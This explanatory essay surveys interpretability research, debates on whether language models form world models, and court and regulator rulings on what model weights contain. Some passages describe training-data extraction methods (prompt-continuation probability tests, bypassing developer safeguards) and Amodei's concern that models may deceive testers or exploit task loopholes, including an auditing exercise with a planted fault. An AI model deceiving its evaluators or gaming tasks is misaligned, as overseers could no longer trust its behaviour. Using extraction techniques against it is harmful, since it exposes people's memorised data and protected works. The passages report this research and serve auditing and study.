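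In the 2026 paper *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues reconcile the positive and negative results by separating two uses of autoencoders. They argue that autoencoders may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering concepts nobody had thought of. The base64 feature and the detection of harmful requests both fit this account. Under it, an AI auditor would use an autoencoder to find concepts to test for and a probe to test for them.

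### Concepts that form a circle

Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that a concept is a single direction. Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues challenged this in the 2024 paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They found that several language models arrange both the days of the week and the months of the year in circles.

A circle needs two dimensions. If Monday is day 0, the position of day k is

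(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Moving forward two days rotates the position by 4π/7 radians, or about 103 degrees, and moving forward seven days returns it to the start. A circle therefore suits questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday. When the researchers changed a model's position on the circle, its answers to such questions changed, so the model uses the circle.

An autoencoder might still find one feature for Monday, another for Tuesday and so on. Each would be easy to label, but the list would leave out the order of the days, which the calculation requires. Engels and colleagues found the circles by looking for groups of related autoencoder features. Templeton and colleagues had already acknowledged that such higher-dimensional shapes were quite plausible, and later researchers found another example in the curves that represent dates in Llama 2.

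These results count against a particular theory of how models represent things. They don't support the view that models represent nothing, because a circle of days that a model uses to count has more structure than a list of separate days.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and other universities posed a more serious challenge to the idea of internal world models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always suggested a legal next turn, and a probe could read the taxi's current position from their activations with over 90 per cent accuracy. By the standards of the early Othello-GPT experiments, the models seemed to have learned a map.

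Vafa and colleagues applied a stricter test, based on a result in the theory of computation. A model with a coherent map should allow the same set of onward journeys after two routes that end at the same junction, and different sets after two routes that end at different junctions. The models often failed. The researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted one model's directions and found that it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets.

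The model had learned enough to describe ordinary journeys, but its errors mattered when it had to find a way around closed streets. Vafa told MIT News that closing just 1 per cent of the streets reduced its accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

The same tests gave a better result for an Othello model trained on random legal games, which had a nearly coherent representation of the game. A model trained on championship games did not. Random games include many positions that good players avoid, so a model can't predict them well with shortcuts that work only in skilled play. This suggests that whether a model forms a coherent world model depends partly on its training data, and that a finding about one model may not apply to another with the same design.

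In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues turned to physics. They trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law of gravitation gives this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model's predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got nonsensical laws, which differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

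The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law, just as Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately without it. This undermines the inference that a model understands causes because it predicts well. The model may still represent something about planets. It may even represent the force in a form that brief further training doesn't bring out, just as Othello-GPT's board was hard to find until researchers looked for "mine" and "theirs".

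This matters most to regulators when they approve a system based on its test results. Good results in ordinary conditions are some reason to expect good results in unusual ones if the system has a coherent model of its task, but much less reason if it has a collection of shortcuts. Nobody can yet reliably tell which kind of system they have, which is a reason to test a navigation system with closed roads.

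### How the critics answered

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in May 2025. They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and argue that people who find meaning in the output supply it themselves, as A did with the octopus's messages. Features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge don't directly refute this. Bender had accepted in 2020 that models capture similarities between words, and she could say that the feature links the bridge's name to other words and pictures without referring to the bridge. But such features make it harder to describe the models as merely stitching text together, as the stochastic parrots paper did, because the same feature responds to mentions of the bridge in different languages and to photographs of it. This evidence would not affect most of the book's proposals, such as openness about training data and stronger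 protection for workers.

Melanie Mitchell engaged most closely with the research on internals. In *LLMs and World Models*, a two-part essay from February 2025, she returned to the question of whether language models form humanlike concepts and reviewed the work on Othello-GPT and the taxi study. She found the evidence for humanlike world models unconvincing and thought that a large "bag of heuristics" might explain much of what the models do. These heuristics are narrow rules, such as one that predicts a legal move from a few particular squares. Probes and interventions could still succeed if she is right, because a model can use an internal representation of the board for some purposes and shortcuts for others, as Nanda and colleagues had reported.

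The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in June 2025 that language models fail to build robust models of the world. In one of his examples, models that had read the rules of chess and huge numbers of games still sometimes made illegal moves, which a program that tracked the board properly would never do. Like Hinton's puzzle about the painted rooms, this is evidence about behaviour and doesn't directly show what a model represents internally. Othello-GPT also makes occasional illegal moves, but interventions show that it uses an internal representation of the board. An illegal move is therefore good evidence that a model's representation is unreliable, but not that it has none. Illegal moves by 2025 models are also weak evidence about later models.

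Yann LeCun applies a different standard. When he says that language models lack a world model, he means that they can't predict the consequences of actions and so plan. Llama 2's internal map of place names doesn't give it that ability. Claude's planning of rhymes comes closer, but it covers only the next few words of a poem. LeCun wants systems that have this ability and learn largely from video. He said in March 2025 that he was no longer very interested in language models, and in November he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company that would pursue another approach.

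These disagreements continued into 2026. In July, Quanta Magazine described the science as "far from settled" in its introduction to an article on whether AI reasons "right for the wrong reasons".

### Whether capability changed more minds

People who came to believe that language models understand may have been persuaded by what the models could do, and little by findings about their internals. Some of the evidence supports this. In the mid-2022 survey, 51 per cent of language researchers agreed that a text-trained model could in principle understand language. Othello-GPT appeared that October, so neither it nor any of the later findings can explain that result. Hinton also argued mainly from GPT-4's answers. Ng is the clearest exception, because he named Othello-GPT as his reason, but he didn't say in that statement what he had believed before.

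Later models solved much harder problems than the paint puzzle. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That score earns a gold medal. The problems are new each year, so the models can't have just copied the solutions from their training data. But these results cannot explain the statements by Bender, Mitchell and Marcus, which came earlier. The results did come before LeCun announced his departure from Meta, but he had already said in March that he was losing interest in language models. The Olympiad results and the harder mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 also came too late to explain the policy debates of 2023 and 2024.

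How far such a proof should change someone's mind depends on what they mean by understanding. It is very strong evidence for a pragmatist, who thinks understanding consists in using language and ideas correctly. For an internalist, it leaves open how the model found the proof, since a mathematician can check each step without knowing anything about the model. Vafa's orbits are a reason not to assume that a system with excellent results reached them the way a physicist would, though they don't cast doubt on the results themselves.

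Many arguments about risk depend only on what a model can do. If a model can help someone break into a power company's network, the danger is the same whether it has a coherent representation of the network or a very large collection of heuristics. The difference does matter to an engineer who hopes to find the dangerous ability inside the model and remove it.

Measuring how much capability and findings about internals each contributed would require repeating the 2022 survey with a question about people's reasons. The clearest documented change of mind that research on internals produced in this period was at Google DeepMind. Smith and colleagues describe what they had hoped for from sparse autoencoders and the experiments that led them to lower their expectations. They changed their minds about how well researchers can interpret a model's internals, which is a separate question from whether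 the model understands.

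## What courts and privacy regulators decided a model's weights contain, 2024–2026

While researchers argued about whether features and maps amount to understanding, regulators and judges had to decide whether a model's weights contain personal data or copies of protected works. If the weights contain personal data, European privacy law applies to them, and a company that keeps a copy of the weights may have duties towards the people concerned. If they contain a copy of a song, copyright law may apply too. The decisions conflict, and most of them rest on experiments that extract text from a model, not on research into how it works inside.

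### Hamburg's argument from tokens

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It lets people see, correct and sometimes erase data about themselves. In July 2024, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models do not store personal data.

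OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3 splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to a person. Training then relates tokens to one another through lists of numbers called embeddings. As a result, after "Mü" the model is more likely to predict "ller" than "he", which would make *Mühe*, the German word for effort. The commissioner regards this as a fact about language, not about a woman called Mia Müller.

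The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. A vehicle number looks meaningless, but it serves to identify one car and, through it, the owner. According to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, tokens and embeddings lack this "direct, targeted association to individuals". Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report, which isn't personal data if it contains only aggregated results.

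If this is right, a company could keep a language model on its server without the GDPR applying to the file. Someone whom a chatbot describes falsely could demand a correction of the output but would have no rights over the model. A developer's unlawful use of personal data in training would not make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

However, the argument from tokens would also imply that a hard disk storing Mia Müller's address contains no information about her, because none of the individual ones and zeros is about her. The relevant test is whether the pieces carry information about her in combination. A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so it can have a strong tendency to complete "Mia Müller was born on" with one particular date, even though the same digits occur in many other dates. Embeddings are only the first stage of the calculation,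 and later layers can combine the fragments of a name.

In its footnotes, the commissioner's paper cites Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* and the study by Templeton and colleagues to support the statement that nobody can make targeted changes to a model's learned variables without risking its overall functioning. The Golden Gate Claude demonstration fits that description, but it was an extreme case. In other experiments, the researchers changed particular answers with much smaller side effects.

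More importantly, the same study counts against the commissioner's claim that training removes references to specific individuals. One of the features that led Claude to answer "Sacramento" represented the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Bryant died in 2020 and the GDPR does not protect the dead, but there is no obvious reason a model would handle living celebrities differently. The feature shows that a model can connect a name to facts about one person, which is the kind of association the commissioner had said was missing. It doesn't settle whether Claude's weights are legally personal data.

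### Whether a prompt is a key

The commissioner knew that researchers had made models reproduce personal information from their training data, but gave several reasons for discounting this. A model might produce a matching text by coincidence. Attacks take expertise and time, and attackers need the training data, which developers rarely publish, to confirm that the output is real. Bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany. These obstacles matter because the Court of Justice ignores ways of identifying people that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. One research team had reported spending just $200 on an attack, but the commissioner objected that this covered only the queries, not the researchers' expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of data.

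This argument is better than the one about tokens, but it depends on the cost of an attack, which falls over time. It also assumes that the attacker has no prior knowledge, whereas someone who recognises their own phone number in a chatbot's answer doesn't need nine terabytes of data to confirm it.

Two days after the Hamburg paper, the Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) took a different approach, describing the prompt as the key to identification. It concluded that whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key depends on the application. The same model might then contain personal data when it runs a public chatbot but not when it sorts invoices. The Hamburg commissioner had rejected a comparison with encryption because no key restores all of the training data. That is true, but privacy law protects individuals, and a prompt that restores one person's record is enough to harm that person.

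Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (August 2024) called the Hamburg finding controversial. A month later, California amended its privacy law to say that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The California test depends on what a system can output, so applying it doesn't require deciding what an embedding represents.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (quoted in Varytimidou, *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*). According to *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models*, a model counts as anonymous if there is a low likelihood both that someone could identify,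 directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into it and that someone could extract their data by querying it.

The Board concluded that a model's parameters are not anonymous merely because they are numbers. According to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, it reasoned that parameters might mean nothing to a human reader and still be organised in a way that allows identification. The Board also wrote that training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, represented through mathematical objects. This is the loose sense in which engineers use "represent", which requires the data to be recoverable but leaves open whether the model uses it or has any grasp of whom it concerns.

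A regulator can apply the Board's test without any theory of meaning, by attacking the model and counting the personal data that comes out, but the test leaves a lot of uncertainty. Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counted 16 uses of "case by case" in the opinion and 161 of "may" or "might", and expected national regulators to diverge. The Board also wanted unlawful training assessed case by case, and it expected companies to investigate how a model was developed before they deploy it, which they would have had much less reason to do under the Hamburg view.

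In July 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner opened a public consultation on AI models (BfDI, 2025). The announcement started from the premise that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data. This doesn't quite contradict the Hamburg data protection authority's position that outputs can contain such information but the model doesn't store it.

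### How researchers extract a book

Copyright cases raise the same question about longer texts, for which the evidence is stronger. In May 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, at Stanford and other universities, published a study of how much of various books they could extract from models with public weights. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is a product:

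P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the correct first token, p₂ the probability it gives to the correct second token given the first, and so on. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if P was above one half. This is a demanding standard, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent would have a P of only about 0.5 per cent. To reach one half, it has to average about 98.6 per cent per token, and ordinary prose is much less predictable than that.

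The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 passed this test for 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. The figure for an earlier Llama model of similar size was 4.4 per cent. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta, the figure for Llama 3.1 was 0.13 per cent. Most of the books the team tested had results more like those for Kadrey's novel than those for Harry Potter.

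The comparison between books serves the same purpose as control tasks for probes, because a prompt can give away the text it is supposed to extract. If any fluent model could guess the next 50 tokens from 50 tokens of context, *Sandman Slim* would have scored well too. To extract a book this way, a user must already own it to supply the prompts. That is a reason to doubt that the model competes with the book in shops, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the weights hold the passages.

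Extraction and interpretability research measure different things. An extraction experiment shows that a model can reproduce particular words, but not where in the weights those words are or how the model retrieves them. A model could have a feature for Harry Potter without being able to recite a line of the book, or recite a page without having a separate feature for anything on it.

### Nine German songs

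In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled on whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". The case was brought by GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court found copying both in the models and in their outputs. Only the finding about the models required the judges to decide what the weights contain.

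With web search switched off, GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot for the lyrics of each song, then made simple requests for the chorus or a verse. The answers were recognisable but contained changes, and OpenAI described those for "Männer" and another song as fragmentary. Both sides accepted that the lyrics had been in the training data.

LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) sets out OpenAI's defence at length. The company argued that a model stores no particular training data. It said the parameters reflect relationships and patterns among all the words the model trained on, and no identifiable set of them embodies any one song. It also argued that the probability of a given sequence of words doesn't exist in the model until someone enters a prompt. For OpenAI, "memorisation" means only that a model sometimes generates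 text identical to its training data.

A model calculates probabilities only when it receives a prompt, just as a music player calculates the sound only when someone presses play, though the recording is already in the file. GEMA similarly argued that the weights are fixed once training ends, so the same prompt always yields the same probabilities, and that the randomness in a chatbot's answers comes from a later step that uses those probabilities to pick words.

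OpenAI also accused GEMA of provoking the answers. To show how a user could do that, it gave the chatbot a riddle with thirteen clues, such as the result of six times six and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA's case. They reasoned that the riddle supplies nearly all the information, while a request for the lyrics of a named song supplies almost none, so the words must come from the model. They also ruled out chance because of the length and complexity of the texts.

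German law counts something as a copy if it physically fixes a work in a form that people can perceive, directly or with a device. LG München I held that the weights met this definition. An MP3 file is a copy of a song even though compression discards part of the recording, and some image files scatter a picture's information throughout the file. The court therefore did not require anyone to identify the particular weights that hold "Männer". It was enough that training had enabled the model to generate probable token sequences that recognisably reproduced the lyrics.

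The judges expressly left open how memorisation works. They were willing to accept OpenAI's description of the model in terms of patterns, because a model contains the lyrics if someone can reproduce them from it, however its workings are described. They also held that a copy remains a copy even if only someone with special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters, can extract it. Under the Hamburg commissioner's reading of privacy law, by contrast, difficulty of access is a reason to conclude that the model contains nothing relevant.

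The court wrote that the model had taken over the lyrics completely, which went further than its evidence because the chatbot's answers contained errors. GEMA blamed the errors on the random selection of words from the probabilities the model produces. That may be right, and a calculation like the one for Harry Potter could have tested it by measuring the probability of the true lyrics directly. Without that calculation, the answers show only that the models contained recognisable parts of the songs. German copyright also protects parts that are sufficiently original, so the difference probably didn't affect the result.

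As a fallback, OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, which permits copying works to analyse them automatically for patterns, trends and correlations. The court agreed that the exception covers the preparation of training data. It also accepted that a model may carry over abstract rules of syntax, common expressions and semantic relationships into its parameters, because copyright doesn't protect mere information, but it found that memorised lyrics went beyond such information. The court added that the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all if developers have no technical means of preventing memorisation.

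Legal scholars are divided. Förster (2026), a law professor who surveyed the reactions, quotes one scholar who found the reasoning convincing at its core. Another, Alexander Peukert, objected that a model's parameters don't represent any particular work. OpenAI has appealed to Munich's higher regional court, where the case was still pending in April 2026.

The same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in another GEMA case on 31 July 2026. The order in LG München I (2026) forbids the company from copying a few songs in the United States for training. Because that prohibition concerns copying during training, it would stand even if the finished model retained nothing.

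The EU's Court of Justice may not soon settle what a model's weights contain. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, claims that Google used its news articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. In an advisory opinion of 3 November 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) treated the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing showed that the articles were in the training data. He considered them anyway and took the view that training involves acts of reproduction. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court's press release on the case, says he advised the judges to declare the training questions inadmissible. If they follow him, they can decide the case on what the chatbot retrieves from the web, without addressing the weights.

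### London, San Francisco and Washington

A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. That left a claim about importing an "infringing copy", which UK law defines as an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK.

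Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying its photographs, even if the weights did not contain the photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument, holding that an infringing copy has to be a copy and that the weights do not store Getty's works and never have. She relied on expert evidence about how such models work and described the weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training, much as OpenAI did in Munich.

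The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA showed the judges recognisable lyrics, while Getty's case in London rested on how the model was made. Image models can also memorise. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion, though they had to generate millions of pictures to find them. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

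In the United States, a federal court ruled on the training of a model without deciding whether its weights contained copies of books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, several authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books and argued that the trained models retained compressed copies. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco assumed that they did. He still held that the training was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, because its purpose was so different from that of the books and because Anthropic's filters had kept infringing text from reaching users. The authors' strongest claim was that Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books to build a library. Alsup did not excuse this, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

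The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress but doesn't decide cases, had addressed the weights more directly a month earlier, in a pre-publication report on training. Technology companies had told the Office that models contain only statistical relationships, while others pointed to outputs nearly identical to works in the training data. The Office concluded that whether weights contain copies depends on the model and the work. Where a model has memorised substantial protected expression, the Office saw a strong argument that copying its weights also copies the work. This matters to anyone who distributes an open-weight model, because every download would then make another copy of the work.

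The Office also rejected the argument that training is harmless because models extract only unprotected facts about language. It replied that models absorb how writers choose and arrange words across sentences and whole documents, and that this is what makes writing expressive. A finding that models learn only the meanings of words would undermine that reply, but not the Office's point about memorised text.

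American appeals courts have so far said little about what a model's weights contain. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court ruled against a former rival of the legal publisher in September 2026. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI.

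### What the patterns defence depends on

Much interpretability research supports OpenAI's statement that its models learn patterns. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is not a stored copy of any sentence about the bridge. But it does not follow that the models contain no copies, which OpenAI also needed to show. A model can learn general patterns from most of its training data and still memorise the texts that appear there most often. Llama 3.1 could reproduce much of Harry Potter but almost none of *Sandman Slim* with the same weights.

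Under the dependence test, the Munich finding would change if the lyrics had come from the prompts or a web search, but not if GPT-4 turned out to understand the songs, or to understand nothing. A singer who writes down "Männer" from memory makes a copy even if she understands every word, just as a photocopier does. The judgment therefore doesn't support critics who call language models parrots, and proof that OpenAI's models have rich concepts would not help the company.

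Evidence about what a model represents could help a developer rely on the text and data mining exception. The Munich court allowed a model to keep grammar and semantic relationships but not songs, so a developer would have a good defence if it could show that its model had retained only the former. To be convincing, the evidence would have to cover the particular work in dispute. A catalogue of interpretable features can't do that, because a model in which researchers have found a thousand concepts could still contain a memorised verse.

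None of the three courts based its findings about the weights on interpretability research. The Munich court, LG München I, cited studies of memorisation, including Carlini and colleagues' 2021 work on extracting training data and an essay by Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann called *The Files are in the Computer*. Its only comments on the inner workings were that nobody fully understands what each layer does, and that early layers presumably pick up grammar while later ones capture more abstract relationships. It also stated, without argument, that language models understand natural language. The Court of Justice of the European Union put "understand" in quotation marks in its press release, but neither court's choice of wording affected its legal reasoning.

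Interpretability may become more useful when a court has to enforce an order like the one in Munich. OpenAI told the judges that it adjusts its models after training to stop them reproducing training text, and that no current method can make a model unlearn a particular text. A model that does not reproduce "Männer" when asked might therefore still contain it, and under the Munich ruling, lyrics that only an expert could extract still count as a copy. To find out whether a developer had removed the lyrics or only hidden them, a court would need evidence beyond the chatbot's answers.

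## What governments wrote about interpretability, 2025–2026

The courts and privacy regulators that ruled on model weights made almost no use of interpretability research. Governments writing safety rules had more reason to want it, because a model that can deceive its testers may pass any test of its behaviour. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked governments to help the field mature before AI became much more powerful. Over the next year and a half, governments promised research money and imposed disclosure duties, and the EU arranged for outside evaluators to examine the internals of models. None of the main laws and plans required anyone to look for a specific thing inside a model.

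### Amodei's case for urgency

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that several problems arise because nobody can explain precisely why a model produces the words it does. Developers can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive people, and questioning the model isn't a reliable test. People who worry about deception can't prove their case either, because no one can observe deceptive reasoning inside a model. Their arguments are mostly theoretical, and some readers find them compelling while others find them laughable. Developers also discover jailbreaks only by trial and error. If they could see inside a model, they might be able to identify the dangerous knowledge it contains and block every way of extracting it.

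Amodei wants a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, from a tendency to lie to a vulnerability to jailbreaks. His best evidence that this is practical is an exercise at Anthropic. One team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But unlike an inspector of a new model, the teams knew there was a fault to find.

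He slightly overstates how much Anthropic had found. He writes that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. But only about 12 million of those features were ever active on the sample text, so by his estimate Anthropic had found closer to 1 per cent of the concepts than 3 per cent.

Amodei asked governments to pass a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed requiring the tests themselves because the methods were so new that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He also asked for strict controls on exporting AI chips to China, arguing that if democracies had a lead of one or two years, they could use some of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

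The disclosure proposal doesn't depend on whether interpretability works, because regulators and customers learn something even if a company reports that it has no useful way of examining its models. The argument about chips holds only if researchers can use the extra time to build better tools. Amodei expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, and thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both of the earliest dates were right, the gap would be four years, and a two-year lead wouldn't close it. He could reply that partial progress also helps, and that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also supports export controls for other reasons.

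Anthropic had a commercial interest in both proposals. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and Amodei wrote that the company would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations. This interest is a reason to check the arguments against what other researchers found.

### The reply from Hendrycks and Hiscott

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They criticize mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model by tracing the neurons and circuits behind its behavior. They argue that language models are complex systems, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't forecast rain by following individual molecules. People can't fully explain their own decisions either, and a driver often can't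 say why they chose one parking space over the next.

They also argue that no explanation of an advanced model can be both complete and short. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a paragraph could describe everything the model does, the model would not need to be so large.

This is a good argument against expecting a short description of a whole model, but a weaker one against explaining a single decision, because most of the model may not matter to that decision. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then named Austin as its capital, one sentence was enough to describe the main step, although it left out most of the calculation. Hendrycks and Hiscott's better objection is that short explanations leave out exceptions. Accidents often happen in unusual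 cases, so an explanation that is right about ordinary behaviour may be wrong in the cases that matter most to a safety engineer.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different collection of text it responded to other kinds. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that were involved in one task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those parts explained less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott add DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders and conclude that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

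That conclusion is too strong as a judgment of the science, since interventions had shown that models use some of the structures researchers found, but it was closer to the truth about practical uses. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, who want the field to succeed, accept in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that much of its work has had little practical effect. They report that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas, and rarely because the findings changed how anyone trained or tested a model. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to making interpretability useful, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described them as not useful enough in this sense.

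Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped develop it, and they report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. The evidence for this approach is also mixed. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which ordinary prompting or further training often controlled models better than interpretability methods did. The two approaches also overlap more than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest, because the steering in the experiments with Claude adds or subtracts a direction spread across many neurons.

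### Dead salmon and clean neurons

Later evidence supported each side on different points. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field with neuroscience before 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard software reported parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotional scenes, because it tested many locations without allowing for chance. If a scan covers 50,000 locations and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 50 will appear to respond by chance.

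Something similar can happen with language models, which have millions of features and neurons to search through. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even some methods based on intervention produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

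This doesn't discredit every earlier finding, since both the Othello-GPT study and Anthropic's first autoencoder study used a randomised network for comparison. A regulator who receives an interpretability report could reasonably ask for the same check, because a method that finds "deception" even in a random network can't provide evidence of it in a trained model.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire was much more hopeful about what there is to find. He had helped to establish the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons, but now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7 per cent have two related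 jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure.

He argues that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things began by detecting one thing and came to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, researchers may not need a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and Hendrycks and Hiscott were too quick to suggest that models may have no neat set of concepts that people can understand.

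Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what he counts as one job. They also describe single neurons, but a regulator would want to know what a model will do, which depends on how its neurons work together. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous blog post (testingthewaters, 2026), praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to models whose designs are secret, which are the models most of the new laws are about.

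### Money, disclosure and access

A government can pay for research on model internals, make companies disclose how they manage risks, or require someone to examine the models. In July 2025, the United States published its AI Action Plan and the EU published a code of practice to accompany its AI Act. California enacted SB 53, its law on advanced AI, in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December.

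| Instrument | Legal force | Money for interpretability research | Disclosure of safety practices | Rules on examining internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | Policy for federal agencies | Yes | No duty on companies | None |
| EU AI Act | Binding | No | Yes | The Commission can demand access to a model, but no set method |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | No | Yes | Evaluators get access to activations, but no set method |
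| California's SB 53 | Binding | No | Yes | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 2027 | No | Yes | None |

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has a section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". It begins, as quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), with an admission that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Andreessen Horowitz had told the previous president the opposite in 2023. The firm's claim clearly had not become federal policy, though this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, since a different administration wrote the plan.

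According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, the White House plan justifies interpretability research by the difficulty of using unpredictable AI systems in high-stakes national security work. Under the plan, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is to start a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack with two civilian bodies, the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This argument depends on models having internal structure that engineers can find and use, but not on whether models understand anything, since an officer who relies on a system to identify targets needs to know when it will fail either way.

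*Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts interpretability research "at the heart" of the plan. That exaggerates its place, because it is one of 15 headings in the first of the plan's three parts, and the first heading is about removing regulation. The plan applies mainly to the government and not to private companies, as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* notes, so a developer could ignore the section on interpretability without breaking any rule.

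### What the EU lets evaluators see

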